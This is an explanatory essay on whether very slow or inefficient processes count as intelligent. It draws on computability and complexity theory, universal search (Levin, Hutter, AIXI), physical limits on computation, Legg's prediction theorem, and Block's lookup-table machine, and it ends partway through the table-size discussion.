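# Does a very slow and inefficient mind count as intelligent? The lower bounds of intelligence

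## What is being asked about the least possible mind?

The lower bounds of intelligence are the limits, if there are any, below which a process is too slow, too wasteful or too small to count as intelligent. The subject lies between the philosophy of mind, which deals with what counts as thinking, and the theory of computation, which deals with what a procedure can achieve and the resources it needs.

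Suppose a clever person and a machine get the same hard problems: a theorem to prove, a chess position to win, and a bridge to design within a budget. The person solves them in a month. The machine also solves them all, and no one could tell its answers from the person's. But it finds them by writing out every possible string of letters and testing each in turn, which takes many times the age of the universe. Is the machine intelligent, even though its method has almost nothing in common with the person's?

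Someone who denies that the machine is intelligent might object that it is slow, that nearly all of its work is wasted, or that it never understands anything about the problems. A process can be open to one of these objections and not the others. Distinguishing them takes a few ideas from the theory of computation.

### Algorithms, steps and universal machines

An algorithm is a recipe that a person can follow by rote. Euclid's method for finding the largest number that divides two given numbers is a short example. For 35 and 12, dividing 35 by 12 leaves a remainder of 11, dividing 12 by 11 leaves 1, and dividing 11 by 1 leaves 0. The last remainder before 0 is the answer, so 35 and 12 have no common divisor larger than 1.

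The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) gives four conditions for an "effective method", the logicians' term for such a recipe. It has a finite number of exact instructions and produces its result in a finite number of steps. A human could, at least in principle, carry it out with only paper and pencil, and would need no insight, intuition or ingenuity to do so. The last condition matters for the puzzle because Euclid's method meets it as fully as testing every string of letters does. A clerk can apply Euclid's method without any cleverness, because whoever devised it supplied whatever cleverness it contains.

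This informal list leaves "insight" unexplained, by the encyclopedia's own account. The mathematician Alan Turing found an exact substitute in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem* (1936), where he compared a person doing a calculation to a machine with a finite number of internal conditions and a paper tape divided into squares. The machine scans one square at a time. Its condition and the symbol on the square determine whether it writes or erases a symbol, moves one square left or right, or changes its condition. His first example prints 0 and 1 alternately for ever. It cycles through four internal conditions, one for each action: printing 0 and moving right, skipping a square, printing 1 and moving right, and skipping another square. An elementary move of this kind is a step. Other machines have larger steps (a modern processor can add two long numbers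 in one), so a count of steps always depends on the choice of machine.

Turing then showed that a string of symbols can encode the complete rules of any such machine. For example, a 47-digit whole number encodes the rules of the machine that alternates 0 and 1. He then designed one machine that reads such a string from its tape and does whatever the encoded machine would do. This property is called universality, and it means that one machine, given enough time and memory, can carry out any computation that any other machine can.

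Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, later illustrated the same idea with a human clerk who has an unlimited supply of paper and a book of rules. Given a different book, the clerk does a different job. Turing wrote that, "considerations of speed apart", universality makes it unnecessary to design a new machine for each new task. To pass for another machine in conversation, a computer also needs enough storage and speed. His example of a slow computer was the Analytical Engine, the mechanical computer that Charles Babbage planned in the nineteenth century and never completed. Turing estimated that it was about a hundred times slower than the computer then running at Manchester, but he still regarded all digital computers as in a sense equivalent.

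The Church-Turing thesis, which Turing and the logician Alonzo Church reached independently in the 1930s, is the claim that a Turing machine can carry out every effective method, meaning any method a person could follow by rote. The truth-table test, for example, checks whether a logical formula is true whatever its letters stand for. For "p or not p" the table has two rows, one with p true and one with p false, and the formula is true in both. A clerk can do this by rote, so according to the thesis some Turing machine can do it too. Nobody can prove the thesis like a theorem, because the idea of working by rote is informal.

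The thesis is also narrower than people often think. It concerns what a person can do by following rules. In *Computational Complexity*, Mole (2025) uses the name for a broader claim, that a Turing machine can model the information processing in any physically possible system, to any degree of precision. An argument from Turing machines to brains needs the broader claim. Neither claim limits how long a computation may take. The truth table for a formula with thirty letters has more than a billion rows, but working through it still counts as a method under the thesis.

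### Running time

Complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies the resources computation uses, brings time back into consideration. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* sets out the usual conventions. A method's running time is the number of basic steps it needs on the hardest input of a given size, and its memory use is the number of storage locations it needs. For a problem about numbers, the size is the number of digits, not the number itself. Euclid's method never needs more remainders than about five times the number of decimal digits, so a pair of eighteen-digit numbers takes at most ninety.

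Theorists are most interested in how running time grows with the size of the problem. Multiplying two numbers by the method taught in schools takes roughly as many steps as the square of the number of digits, so ten digits take about 100 steps and twenty take about 400. Running time that grows like this, as a fixed power of the size, is called polynomial. Exponential running time multiplies by a fixed factor whenever the size grows by one unit. For example, the simplest way to find a number's divisors is to try every smaller number in turn, and each extra decimal digit makes this take ten times longer. A number of 60 binary digits is larger than the age of the universe in seconds, so a person who had tried one divisor per second since the universe began would still not have finished. Stopping at the square root saves a lot of work, but the work still more than triples with each extra decimal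 digit.

In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2011) compares the gap between polynomial and exponential growth to the difference between reading a 400-page book and reading every possible book of that length. He argues that the quantitative gaps in complexity theory are so vast that one has to treat them as qualitative. The line between polynomial and exponential is also useful because it hardly depends on the machine. A tape machine is far slower than a laptop, but moving a method from one to the other does not turn polynomial growth into exponential growth. Quantum computers may be an exception, since they can solve some problems in polynomial time that no known method can solve that fast on an ordinary machine.

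The line between polynomial and exponential time is still crude. Aaronson points out that a method taking 1.00000001ⁿ steps on a problem of size n is exponential but would be much faster in practice than a polynomial method taking n¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ steps. The convention survives because such cases are rare. A more serious problem for applying these ideas to minds is that running time normally means the time for the worst case, which a creature may never meet. "Exponential" describes how running time grows with the size of the problem, so a small enough problem can still be quick to solve. Mole gives the example of checking whether a set of sentences is consistent, which may be unfeasible for sets of arbitrary size but is easy for a set small enough to hold in human working memory.

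### Speed and efficiency

In everyday speech, "slow" can mean low speed or low efficiency, and a process can be high in one and low in the other. Speed is the number of elementary steps a process takes per second. Efficiency is how few steps, and how little memory, energy or data, it needs for a given result.

Two machines look up names in an alphabetical directory. One starts at the first entry and checks each in order, at a billion checks a second. The other makes only one check a second, but it starts in the middle, checks whether the name comes earlier or later, discards the other half, and repeats this with what is left. If the name is the last in the directory, the lookup times are as follows.

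| Entries in the directory | Entry by entry, a billion checks a second | By halving, one check a second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 1 second | 30 seconds |
| 35 billion | 35 seconds | about 35 seconds |
| 1 trillion | about 17 minutes | 40 seconds |
| 10¹⁸ (a billion billion) | about 32 years | 60 seconds |

With a billion entries, the wasteful machine is much faster. The two machines take equal time at about 35 billion entries, and beyond that the halving machine's lead grows, because doubling the directory doubles the wasteful machine's work but adds only one check to the halving machine's. Speeding up the wasteful machine raises this crossover point but doesn't remove it. If it became a thousand times faster, it would stay ahead up to about 45 trillion entries, and it would still take more than eleven days to search the largest directory in the table.

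The work grows as it did in the arithmetic above if we measure the directory's size by the number of digits needed to number its entries. Each extra digit makes the directory ten times longer, which multiplies the entry-by-entry machine's work by ten and adds three or four checks to the halving machine's.

Halving works only because the directory is in alphabetical order. If the entries were shuffled, checking the middle one would not help locate the name, and going through them one by one would be as good as any other method. A method's efficiency therefore depends on the problem. The halving machine exploits a regularity that the other machine does not use. Somebody had to create that regularity by sorting the names, which takes tens of billions of comparisons for a billion entries. Counting steps does not settle whether exploiting a regularity amounts to insight.

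### Two different floors

The question "How little could a mind get by with?" can be about a concept or about machines, and discussions often shift between the two.

The conceptual question is whether a process that reaches the same results with more and more time and resources would at some point stop counting as intelligent. If there is such a point, it is the efficiency floor, the least efficiency at which a process still counts as intelligent. We cannot locate it by measuring machines without some view of what intelligence is, and definitions of intelligence differ over whether efficiency matters at all.

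The hardware floor is the least computation and memory needed for a given level of thinking at a given speed. For example, suppose the task is to find any name in a directory of a billion entries within ten seconds. In the worst case, each check rules out no more than half of the remaining entries, so no method that works by checking entries can guarantee success in fewer than 30 checks. The machine must therefore be able to make at least three checks a second. We can calculate this without deciding whether looking up names takes intelligence.

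The same ten-second limit shows that the two floors can favor different machines. The machine that makes one check a second fails the test because its hardware is slow, although it uses the fewest checks that any method could guarantee, while the machine that makes a billion checks a second passes even though nearly all of its checks are unnecessary. If there were an efficiency floor for directory searches, the slower machine would be better placed to clear it.

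Whether minds have an efficiency floor and how much hardware they need are separate questions. Suppose philosophers agreed that there is no efficiency floor, so that the machine testing every string of letters is intelligent. An engineer who needed answers within the hour still wouldn't know how large a computer to build. Or suppose engineers found that the hardware floor for human-level thought at human speed was a cheap laptop. A computer a million times more powerful could still spend its time on exhaustive search, trying every candidate in order until one passed a test, and whether that was intelligent would remain an open question. An efficient program on a machine ten times too slow would take ten times as long over each thought, but it would use the same number of steps, so an efficiency floor could not exclude it.

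Aaronson similarly separates the question of whether a conversation program that passed for human would deserve to be called conscious, or a person, from the question of whether anyone could write such a program. He complains that opponents of machine intelligence often answer no to the first question but support that answer with difficulties that bear on the second. It is easy to confuse the two floors in the same way. The argument "That program would need a computer larger than the universe, so it would not really be thinking" draws a conclusion about the concept of thinking from a fact about hardware. The conclusion follows only if there is a limit on the resources that thinking can use, which is the point in dispute.

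The floors also call for different evidence. People argue about the efficiency floor using definitions and imagined cases. Building a machine helps with the hardware floor, because if the machine works, the floor is no higher than that machine. Proving that nothing smaller would work is far harder. Nearly all theorists believe that some problems with quickly checkable answers have no quick method of solution, but they haven't been able to prove it, so Aaronson sees little hope of proving a minimum time or memory for passing as human in conversation. Turing instead guessed how much storage would be enough. He believed that within about fifty years a computer with a storage capacity of about a billion binary digits, some six thousand times that of the Manchester machine, could be programmed so well that an average questioner would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying it correctly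 after five minutes. The minimum storage needed could be far smaller.

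## Can a program with no insight solve any problem, given enough time?

The strongest case for the machine that tests every string of letters rests on theorems showing that a short program with no knowledge of any subject can match the best specialist program anyone could write. This holds across a very wide class of problems, with a slowdown that stays fixed however large the problems become. The slowdown is usually so great that the program is useless, but it should not count against the program if intelligence depends only on what a process eventually achieves.

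### Perfect chess and the British Museum

In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950), the mathematician Claude Shannon explained how a machine could in principle play chess perfectly. It would list every legal move in the current position, then every reply to each move, and so on until every line of play had ended in a win, a loss or a draw, as the rules guarantee it will. The machine would then work backwards from these results. If it is White's turn, a position is a win for White when at least one move leads to another win for White. If it is Black's turn, the position is a win for White only when every move does. Repeating this step back to the current position gives the correct move, and the machine doesn't need to be given the information that a queen is worth more than a pawn.

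Shannon estimated that a typical chess position has about 30 legal moves, so one move by each side gives roughly 1,000 possibilities. A game of 40 moves by each side then has about 1,000⁴⁰, or 10¹²⁰, lines of play. He wrote that a machine checking one line per microsecond would need more than 10⁹⁰ years to choose its first move. This greatly understates the time, since 10¹²⁰ microseconds is about 3 × 10¹⁰⁶ years.

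Storing results would avoid most of this work. Many lines of play reach the same position, and Shannon estimated that there are only about 10⁴³ positions. A machine with enough memory to store the result for each position would never have to work out the same one twice, and at one position per microsecond it would finish in roughly 3 × 10²⁹ years. That is still far too long, but it is shorter by a factor of about 10⁷⁷. The improvement required no knowledge of chess, which shows that two programs can both lack insight and still differ enormously in efficiency.

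Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon made a similar comparison using a program they ran. Their Logic Theorist looked for proofs in elementary logic, using rules of thumb to choose promising lines of attack and ignore the rest. They compared it with a method they nicknamed the British Museum algorithm, after the idea that monkeys at typewriters would eventually reproduce every book in the museum. This method builds every possible proof in a systematic order until one ends in the desired theorem. *Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving* (Newell, Shaw and Simon, 1958) reports that the Logic Theorist proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in a chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, the treatise on logic by Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell. It ran on a computer that performed about 15,000 operations a second. About half of the proofs took less than a minute, and most of the others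 took between one and five minutes. The paper estimates that the British Museum algorithm would need hundreds or even thousands of years to prove theorems like these, which makes it at least ten million times slower.

The Logic Theorist, however, was not guaranteed to find a proof. It stopped after a while, and it failed on 14 of the 52 theorems. Its success also depended on which earlier theorems it had in memory. With all of them, it proved theorem 2.12 in about ten seconds. With none, it found no proof, and with only one, supplied as a hint, it took fifteen minutes. The British Museum algorithm needs no hints and would eventually prove all 52, because each has a proof. Which program is better at proving theorems therefore depends on whether time counts.

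### Levin's universal search

Shannon's machine and the British Museum algorithm both search through candidate answers. In 1973 the mathematician Leonid Levin described a search that goes through candidate programs instead. *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (Hutter, 2002) summarizes it. The search applies to problems where testing an answer is easy but finding one may be hard, such as factoring. Nobody knows a fast way to find two large numbers from their product, but anyone who has the two numbers can check them by multiplying.

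The search uses a code in which programs are strings of 0s and 1s and no program is the beginning of another. It runs all programs at once and gives each program of l bits a 2⁻ˡ share of the computer's time, so a 3-bit program gets an eighth of the time and a 10-bit program gets 1/1,024. Because no program is the beginning of another, the shares add up to no more than the whole. If every string of bits counted as a program, the 2ˡ programs of any single length l would use up all the time.

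Nearly all of these programs are worthless. Some print nonsense and others run for ever. The search tests each output as it appears, discards it if it fails, and stops at the first one that passes.

Suppose a 10-bit program, which is unrealistically short, would solve the problem and test its answer in a million steps. The program gets one of every 1,024 steps the computer makes, so it finishes within 1.024 billion steps in all. In general, if a program of l bits needs t steps to produce an answer and test it, the search takes at most 2ˡ × t steps, even if nobody knows in advance which program will work. It may take fewer, because another program may succeed first.

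A single processor can share out its time in phases. In phase i, it runs each program shorter than i bits from the beginning, for 2ⁱ⁻ˡ steps, and then starts again in the next phase with twice the allowance:

| Length of program | Steps in phase 10 | Steps in phase 11 | Steps in phase 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 bits | 128 | 256 | 512 |
| 6 bits | 16 | 32 | 64 |
| 9 bits | 2 | 4 | 8 |

Starting again wastes some work, but each phase is about twice as long as the one before, so the waste increases the total work by only a small constant factor.

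An even cruder version, which Hutter takes from a textbook by Ming Li and Paul Vitányi, runs the first program on every second step, the second program on every second remaining step, and so on, in the order 1, 2, 1, 3, 1, 2, 1, 4. The millionth program gets only one step in 2^1,000,000, although it may be only about 20 bits long. Even so, this version is at most a fixed factor slower than Levin's search, because Levin's search is itself a program on the list. That factor is large, but it is the same for every problem.

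Searching through programs can take far fewer steps than searching through answers. Suppose there are 1,000 unknowns, each either 0 or 1, and 1,000 equations, each specifying whether the sum of certain unknowns is odd or even. Trying every combination could take 2¹⁰⁰⁰ attempts, or about 10³⁰¹. The elimination method taught in schools, which uses each equation to remove one unknown, takes roughly a billion steps. If a program for elimination were 300 bits long, Levin's search would find it and finish within about 2 × 10⁹⁹ steps. On these assumptions, the search through programs becomes faster at around 325 unknowns, and its advantage grows as unknowns are added.

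Levin's search is hard to disqualify as inefficient, because the factor 2ˡ depends on the length of the best program and not on the size of the problem. If some program factors numbers in polynomial time, Levin's search does too. The standard distinction between polynomial and exponential time therefore doesn't separate the search from the best program. Excluding the search would take a stricter standard that counts constant factors, which complexity theorists normally ignore.

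An opponent could reply that the successful program deserves the credit, and that the search only ran it. The reply has some merit in the example, since elimination does exploit the structure of the equations. But the search didn't need anyone to invent elimination first. If a person had found the same method by trying ideas at random and keeping the one that worked, we would probably still say that the person had discovered it.

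### Hutter's algorithm and AIXI

Levin's search multiplies the whole running time by 2ˡ on every problem. Hutter's algorithm replaces most of that slowdown with a single delay at the start. It also covers problems whose answers are hard to test, provided that someone can state the problem formally.

The algorithm runs three processes side by side. The first gets 10 per cent of the computer's time and goes through all possible proofs in a formal system of logic. It looks for proofs that a program gives the right output for every input and always finishes within a certain time bound, and it adds each such program to a list. The second process also gets 10 per cent and calculates each listed program's time bound for the given input. The third gets the remaining 80 per cent. It runs the program with the lowest bound so far, first for one step, then for two, four, eight and so on, and switches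 whenever a program with a lower bound turns up.

For an input x, and for any program p on which the first process could find such a proof, the total time is at most

5 × t(x) + d × (time needed to compute t(x)) + c

where t(x) is the time bound of p. The numbers d and c depend on p but not on x. The bound is often quick to compute, so for large inputs the first term dominates, and the algorithm is then only about five times slower than the fastest provably correct program.

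Hutter's example is multiplying two square tables of numbers with n rows each. The ordinary method takes about 2n³ steps. Volker Strassen found one whose time grows as n²·⁸¹, and nobody knows whether a method exists whose time grows as n² log n. If one exists and has a proof of the right kind, Hutter's algorithm is within a factor of about five of it for large enough tables, even though no mathematician has discovered it.

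The difficulty comes entirely from the constant c, which grows as 2 to the power of the proof's length. A 1,000-bit proof is about as long as 125 characters of text, but a search in order of length may go through some 10³⁰¹ candidates before finding it. Hutter calls the constants tremendous and presents the work partly as a warning about the notation computer scientists use for running times, in which 10⁴² and 1 are equivalent because both are constants.

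The algorithm can store its place in the list of proofs, so c adds to its running time only on the first problem of a given kind. After that it spends most of its time running an excellent program. This is a problem for the idea of an efficiency floor, because the same machine would fall below any reasonable floor for its first 10³⁰¹ steps and might rise above it afterwards, without any change in its design.

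Hutter also proved that the fastest program for a task is, in the same sense, among the shortest that provably perform it. By this measure, a clever programmer who writes a longer program can save only a constant number of steps, though that constant may be larger than the number of steps that could have been run since the universe began.

The methods so far answer one isolated question at a time. AIXI, an idealized agent that Hutter introduced in 2000, instead acts in a world. At each turn it receives an observation and a reward. It treats every program that could have produced its observations so far as a hypothesis about the world, and each extra bit in a program's length halves the weight of that hypothesis. It then chooses the action with the highest expected total reward across all the hypotheses. No computer can run AIXI, even with unlimited time, because some programs run for ever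 without producing anything and no general method can identify them all.

Hutter's *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* therefore also describes a version with a chosen maximum program length l and maximum time t, now known as AIXItl. Before each action, AIXItl runs every program of up to l bits for up to t steps and then acts on the best output, which takes about 2ˡ × t steps per action. Because there is no simple test of which action is best, each program must also estimate the reward it will earn. A program qualifies only if there is a proof, up to some maximum length, that its estimates are never too high. *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability* explains that finding these proofs takes a set-up time that is exponential in their maximum length.

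AIXItl then does at least as well as any qualifying program within its limits, by Hutter's measure of expected reward. If a 1,000-bit program qualified and behaved intelligently using a million steps per action, AIXItl would match it using about 10³⁰⁷ steps per action. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* describes the ideal result as an agent that needs only t steps to equal every other t-step agent, which would amount to the final goal of AI. AIXItl misses that ideal by a factor of 2ˡ.

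The mathematician Warren Smith arrived at a similar algorithm in *Mathematical definition of “intelligence” (abbreviated version)* (2006). He defines intelligence by how well something eventually performs on tests that a machine can mark. His algorithm goes through possible programs, calculates how each would have scored on all the questions so far, and uses the one with the best score to answer the next question. It can spend half its time running that program and half looking for a better one. In the long run, it scores at least as well on every such test as any program that runs in polynomial time, after a delay that grows as 2ˡ, where l is the length of that program in bits. In the longer *Mathematical definition of “intelligence” (and consequences)* (2006), Smith calls the obvious versions of the algorithm useless in practice and acknowledges that much of the work rediscovers Hutter's.

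Smith claims that no method could do much better than blind search in the worst case. The secret key of a cipher is in effect a description of an encryption program, and cryptographers believe that nobody can find an l-bit key to a good cipher much faster than by trying all 2ˡ possibilities. If they are right, every general method for finding the best program would be as wasteful as blind search on the hardest problems. A mind that does better must be facing easier problems or starting with some knowledge.

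### How far the universe could search

A search from scratch slows the best program down by these factors, depending on the program's length:

| Length of program | Equivalent in plain text | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| 100 bits | about 12 characters | 10³⁰ |
| 400 bits | 50 characters | 3 × 10¹²⁰ |
| 1,000 bits | 125 characters | 10³⁰¹ |

In *Computational capacity of the universe*, the physicist Seth Lloyd calculated how many operations physics allows. He used a theorem by Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin, under which a physical system's energy limits the number of elementary operations it can perform per second. Lloyd applied this limit to all the matter close enough for its light to have reached us, over the roughly ten billion years since the big bang. He concluded that the universe can have performed at most about 10¹²⁰ operations, on about 10⁹⁰ bits of memory. Counting gravity might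 raise the memory to 10¹²⁰ bits but would only double the number of operations.

Since 10¹²⁰ is about 2³⁹⁹, a universe that had done nothing but search since it began could have covered programs of about 400 bits. This estimate is generous because it allows only one operation per program. If each program needed 10¹⁸ steps, the search could have covered only programs of about 340 bits. A search that restarts its programs in each phase has to store only one at a time, so memory is not the obstacle. Other estimates are close to Lloyd's. *The Observer World* (2026), a paper on cryptography, gives 10¹²¹ operations, or 402 bits. Omohundro (2014), in *The Whole Universe Can’t Search 500 Bits*, starts from 10¹²² operations and gets about 406.

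Omohundro's further claim that the universe could not search 500 bits even as one huge quantum computer is too strong in principle. Lov Grover's quantum search method needs only about the square root of the usual number of attempts, so it could at best double the searchable length to around 800 bits. That is still only 100 characters of text, and real computers are far from such limits. Lloyd's deliberately high estimate for all the computers people had built by about 2001 was some 2 × 10³¹ operations, enough to search programs of about 104 bits.

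How much this rules out depends on the length of the shortest program that does something intelligent at a reasonable speed, which nobody knows. Smith estimates that the biological blueprint for human intelligence takes up 6 or 81 kilobytes, depending on how one models the genes, and says that either figure could be wrong by a factor of three. This is little more than a guess, but even 6 kilobytes is about 48,000 bits, and 2⁴⁸⁰⁰⁰ has more than 14,000 digits. The speed requirement matters because the universal searches are themselves short programs, which Smith says would not be difficult to write out in full in an ordinary programming language. Finding one would not help, because it would be as slow as the search that found it.

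Each bit of a program that someone supplies correctly in advance halves the search, so 900 correct bits would reduce the search for a 1,000-bit program from 10³⁰¹ candidates to 10³⁰. Someone can also supply a programming language that already contains useful operations, which makes the programs built from them shorter. This helps the search as sorting the directory helped the halving machine. Hutter reports that researchers have solved some rather difficult machine-learning problems with Levin's search when they applied it carefully. The more the researchers' choices shortened the search, the weaker these successes are as evidence that a program can solve such problems without insight.

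### Problems that more time does not solve

Levin's search depends on a test that recognizes a correct answer. Arithmetic and logic have such tests, but many other uses of intelligence do not. Smith excludes composing a good tune and understanding a human language from his intelligence tests because only people seem able to judge the results. Hutter says his theorem gives no help with poorly specified problems, and Smith observes that finding a good way to state a real-life problem is often a large part of solving it.

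The bridge in the opening example is somewhere in between. A calculation can check its cost and the loads it will bear. But if the load formula contains a mistake, the search may return a design that passes only because of the mistake. An engineer might notice that the design looked absurd. A defender of the search could add the engineer's judgment to the test, since on the broad reading of the Church-Turing thesis some program could carry out that judgment. The machine would then solve the problem, but it would no longer lack insight.

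A slow program also needs a problem that doesn't change while it computes. In Smith's tests, the next question arrives only when the machine signals that it is ready, and AIXItl needs its environment to stay unchanged for 2ˡ × t steps between actions. This is possible when proving a theorem, but not when playing chess against a clock. Extra computation can't replace missing observations either. If the available data fit two theories equally well, even a machine with unlimited time needs the result of an experiment that distinguishes them.

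Some problems cannot be solved by any program, even with unlimited time. Turing's work implies that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Similarly, an exhaustive search will find a proof of a statement if one exists, but if none exists, the search may run forever without establishing that. An exhaustive search of chess must eventually end because the number of possible games is finite. These limits do little to separate the wasteful machine from a clever one, since they apply to every program, however much insight went into it.

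### Why a powerful predictor cannot be simple

The methods above are short programs that make up for a lack of knowledge by running for a long time. Shane Legg (2006) establishes a different kind of limit in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, where he proves that no short program can be a universal predictor.

In Legg's setting, a program generates an endless sequence of 0s and 1s. A predictor is given the sequence so far and predicts the next symbol. It learns the sequence if it makes only finitely many mistakes, meaning that after some point it is always right. The complexity of a sequence is the length of the shortest program that generates it. Legg gives the predictor unlimited time, memory and data.

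Every predictor fails on some sequence. We can construct such a sequence by running the predictor, writing down the opposite of the symbol it predicts, and repeating. For example, if a predictor starts with 0 and then always repeats the last symbol it saw, this procedure gives 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, and the predictor is wrong every time. The program that generates the sequence is the predictor plus a few extra instructions, so the sequence is hardly more complex than the predictor.

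If a predictor learns every sequence with a complexity of up to n bits, the sequence that defeats it must have a complexity of more than n bits. But that sequence is at most slightly more complex than the predictor, so the predictor must be at least about n bits long, which proves the theorem. Predicting at random does not avoid this limit, because the recipe can always pick the symbol to which the predictor gives the lower probability.

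Legg also shows that a predictor of little more than n bits is enough. It runs all programs of up to n bits and predicts the next output of one that matches the data so far. To determine when it has run them long enough, it needs the number of those programs that produce endless sequences. If a program much shorter than n bits could compute this number, the whole predictor would be shorter than the theorem allows. The designer therefore has to supply the number, which takes about n bits to write down.

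This is a lower bound on complexity, not speed. Legg allowed unlimited time, so making a simple predictor faster would not keep it from failing. The theorem also allows an n-bit predictor to take a trillion years over each symbol. It therefore supports neither a minimum level of efficiency nor the idea that enough time can make up for any lack of knowledge.

Legg's theorem and Smith's result that a short program can eventually match any polynomial-time rival can both be true, because Smith's rivals have to work within a time limit and Legg's sequences do not. Legg agrees that simple predictors can learn some very complex sequences. For example, a program that always predicts 0 will learn any sequence that ends in an unbroken run of 0s, however complicated its beginning. But a simple predictor cannot learn every sequence up to a high level of complexity. The sequence that defeats it comes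 from a program that runs the predictor at every step, so generating the sequence takes longer than predicting it. Legg adds that similar theorems hold for measures of complexity that count running time as well as program length. On a measure that combined the two, a short predictor could meet the theorem's complexity requirement by being slow.

Prediction also lacks the test that Levin's search relies on to confirm an answer before stopping. Two programs may both match every symbol so far and still predict different next symbols.

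### What the theorists use unlimited computing power for

Shannon did not expect anyone to build his perfect player, and he designed a practical one by changing the one step that made the perfect one impossible. The practical machine looks only a few moves ahead, then scores each position with a rough formula. A queen counts 9, a rook 5, a bishop or knight 3 and a pawn 1, adjusted for things like weak pawns and freedom of movement. From there it works backwards exactly as the perfect player would. The impossible procedure defines what the practical one approximates, and it proved a good guide for decades. Smith wrote in 2006 that the best chess programs were still much closer to Shannon's method of trying every move to a fixed depth than to the selective search of human players, although they also needed some chess knowledge and several ingenious shortcuts.

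Smith compared his result to Turing's universal machine. A formal definition of intelligence makes it possible to prove theorems about it, and he proposed an annual contest to measure progress. Hutter hoped that using better theorem-provers instead of blindly listing all proofs would reduce his method's constants enough to bring it closer to practical use, perhaps for special classes of problems. He ended his paper by asking whether searching for the fastest programs on very large inputs would typically produce programs that are fast or slow on inputs of practical size. His examples, including his own algorithm, suggested that they would be slow, but he thought this might only reflect our inability to do better.

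Legg is more doubtful about what the ideal models can teach. He starts from the suggestion that Ray Solomonoff's uncomputable theory of prediction, on which AIXI builds, might help people develop powerful methods that a computer can run. Legg's theorem implies that such methods must be complex, which makes them hard to analyze. He also shows that beyond a moderate level of complexity, the analysis is limited by Gödel's incompleteness theorem, so a predictor can be powerful even if no one can prove it in a given formal system.

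## Would a machine that looks up every answer be intelligent?

An exhaustive search does nearly all its work after the question arrives. A lookup-table machine instead stores a reply to every possible input in advance and only looks up the right one when someone asks. It answers at once, but it wastes memory.

The idea is nearly as old as Turing's conversation test. Drew McDermott's *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test* (2013) traces it to a casual mention by the computer scientist John McCarthy in 1956. In the preface to *Automata Studies*, a collection of papers published that year, McCarthy and his co-editor Shannon wrote that a definition of thinking must take account of "the manner in which the machine arrives at its responses". In the same volume, James Culbertson described robots with a somewhat different control mechanism and admitted that they were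 uneconomical, which McDermott considers one of the great understatements.

### Block's machine

The philosopher Ned Block developed the idea into a full argument in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). He uses "intelligence" to mean having thought or reason at all, regardless of how much. He argues against the view that intelligence is the capacity to give sensible replies in a conversation, whatever the other party types.

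Block tried to make this view as hard to refute as possible. Turing's test relies on a human judge, and judges are easy to fool. In the 1960s, Joseph Weizenbaum wrote a program of about two hundred lines that imitated a psychiatrist by picking out words such as "father" and returning stock questions. His own secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. Block therefore removed the judge and assumed, for the sake of argument, that someone could define a sensible reply. His version of the view also requires only a capacity to reply, so a paralyzed person or someone feigning stupidity still counts as intelligent.

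The machine takes its replies from a list of conversations prepared in advance. People can type only so fast, so the number of different conversations that fit into an hour is finite. A team of programmers lists all those in which one party's remarks are sensible. The programmers write that party's lines for a specific character, such as Block's imaginary Aunt Bertha, to make them convincing. Suppose the interrogator types "Do you keep a garden?" The machine finds every listed conversation that begins with this sentence, picks one at random and types its second sentence, perhaps "Only tomatoes." If the interrogator then types "Why tomatoes?", the machine keeps only the conversations that begin with those three sentences, picks one and types the fourth.

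A second version arranges the conversations as a tree. The programmers write one reply to each possible opening remark, then one reply to each possible response, and so on. The machine follows the branch that matches the conversation so far. This takes only one or two small steps for each character the interrogator types, so the machine is extremely efficient in the number of steps it takes.

By the definition under attack, both versions are intelligent. Block says they have "the intelligence of a toaster", and that all the intelligence they show belongs to the programmers. He concludes that whether behavior is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it, a doctrine he calls psychologism. The argument also applies beyond typed conversation. A being whose eyes delivered a series of pictures made of black and white dots could still be intelligent. It could receive only finitely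 many different series in a given time, so programmers could in principle list a response to each. Block claims only that at least one way of producing replies doesn't count as intelligent, so Martians who reasoned by methods quite different from ours could still be as intelligent as we are.

*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, attributes the machine's lack of intelligence to its linguistic behavior rather than its processing. A table written last year can't answer questions about this morning's news, but as Block points out, neither can a castaway on an island, who can still think. If the machine's behavior differed from a thinker's in some other way, the programmers could presumably correct it by writing better replies, without changing how the machine works.

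### How large the table would be

The 26 letters and a space can form 27⁶³, or about 10⁹⁰, different strings of 63 characters, the length of a sentence of about eleven words. A table with just one bit for each of these possible opening remarks would fill the universe's entire memory, by Lloyd's estimate, which excludes gravity.

Most of these strings are gibberish, and the table can leave them out if the interrogator agrees to type only sensible English. In ordinary English, the preceding letters make the next one so predictable that each character adds only about one bit of information, equivalent to a choice between two alternatives. Each additional character therefore roughly doubles the number of strings the table must hold. There are about 2ⁿ sensible strings of n characters, which reaches 10⁹⁰ at about 300 characters, or some fifty words.

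An hour of conversation is much longer than that. Block starts from the psychologist George Miller's estimate that English has about 10³⁰ grammatical twenty-word sentences. He arbitrarily supposes that 10¹⁵ of them make sense, and allows 100 sentences for the hour. McDermott lets the interrogator type up to 500 characters at a time, mainly using the 10,000 most common words, with a few invented words and some punctuation.

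| Table | What it has to cover | Number of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Any typing | 63 characters from 27 symbols | 10⁹⁰ |
| Sensible English | 300 characters at one bit each | 10⁹⁰ |
| Block's list, one hour | 100 sentences, 10¹⁵ choices for each | 10¹⁵⁰⁰ |
| Block's tree, one hour | the interrogator's 50 sentences | 10⁷⁵⁰ |
| McDermott's tree, one hour | 50 remarks, about 10³⁶⁷ choices for each | 10^18,350 |

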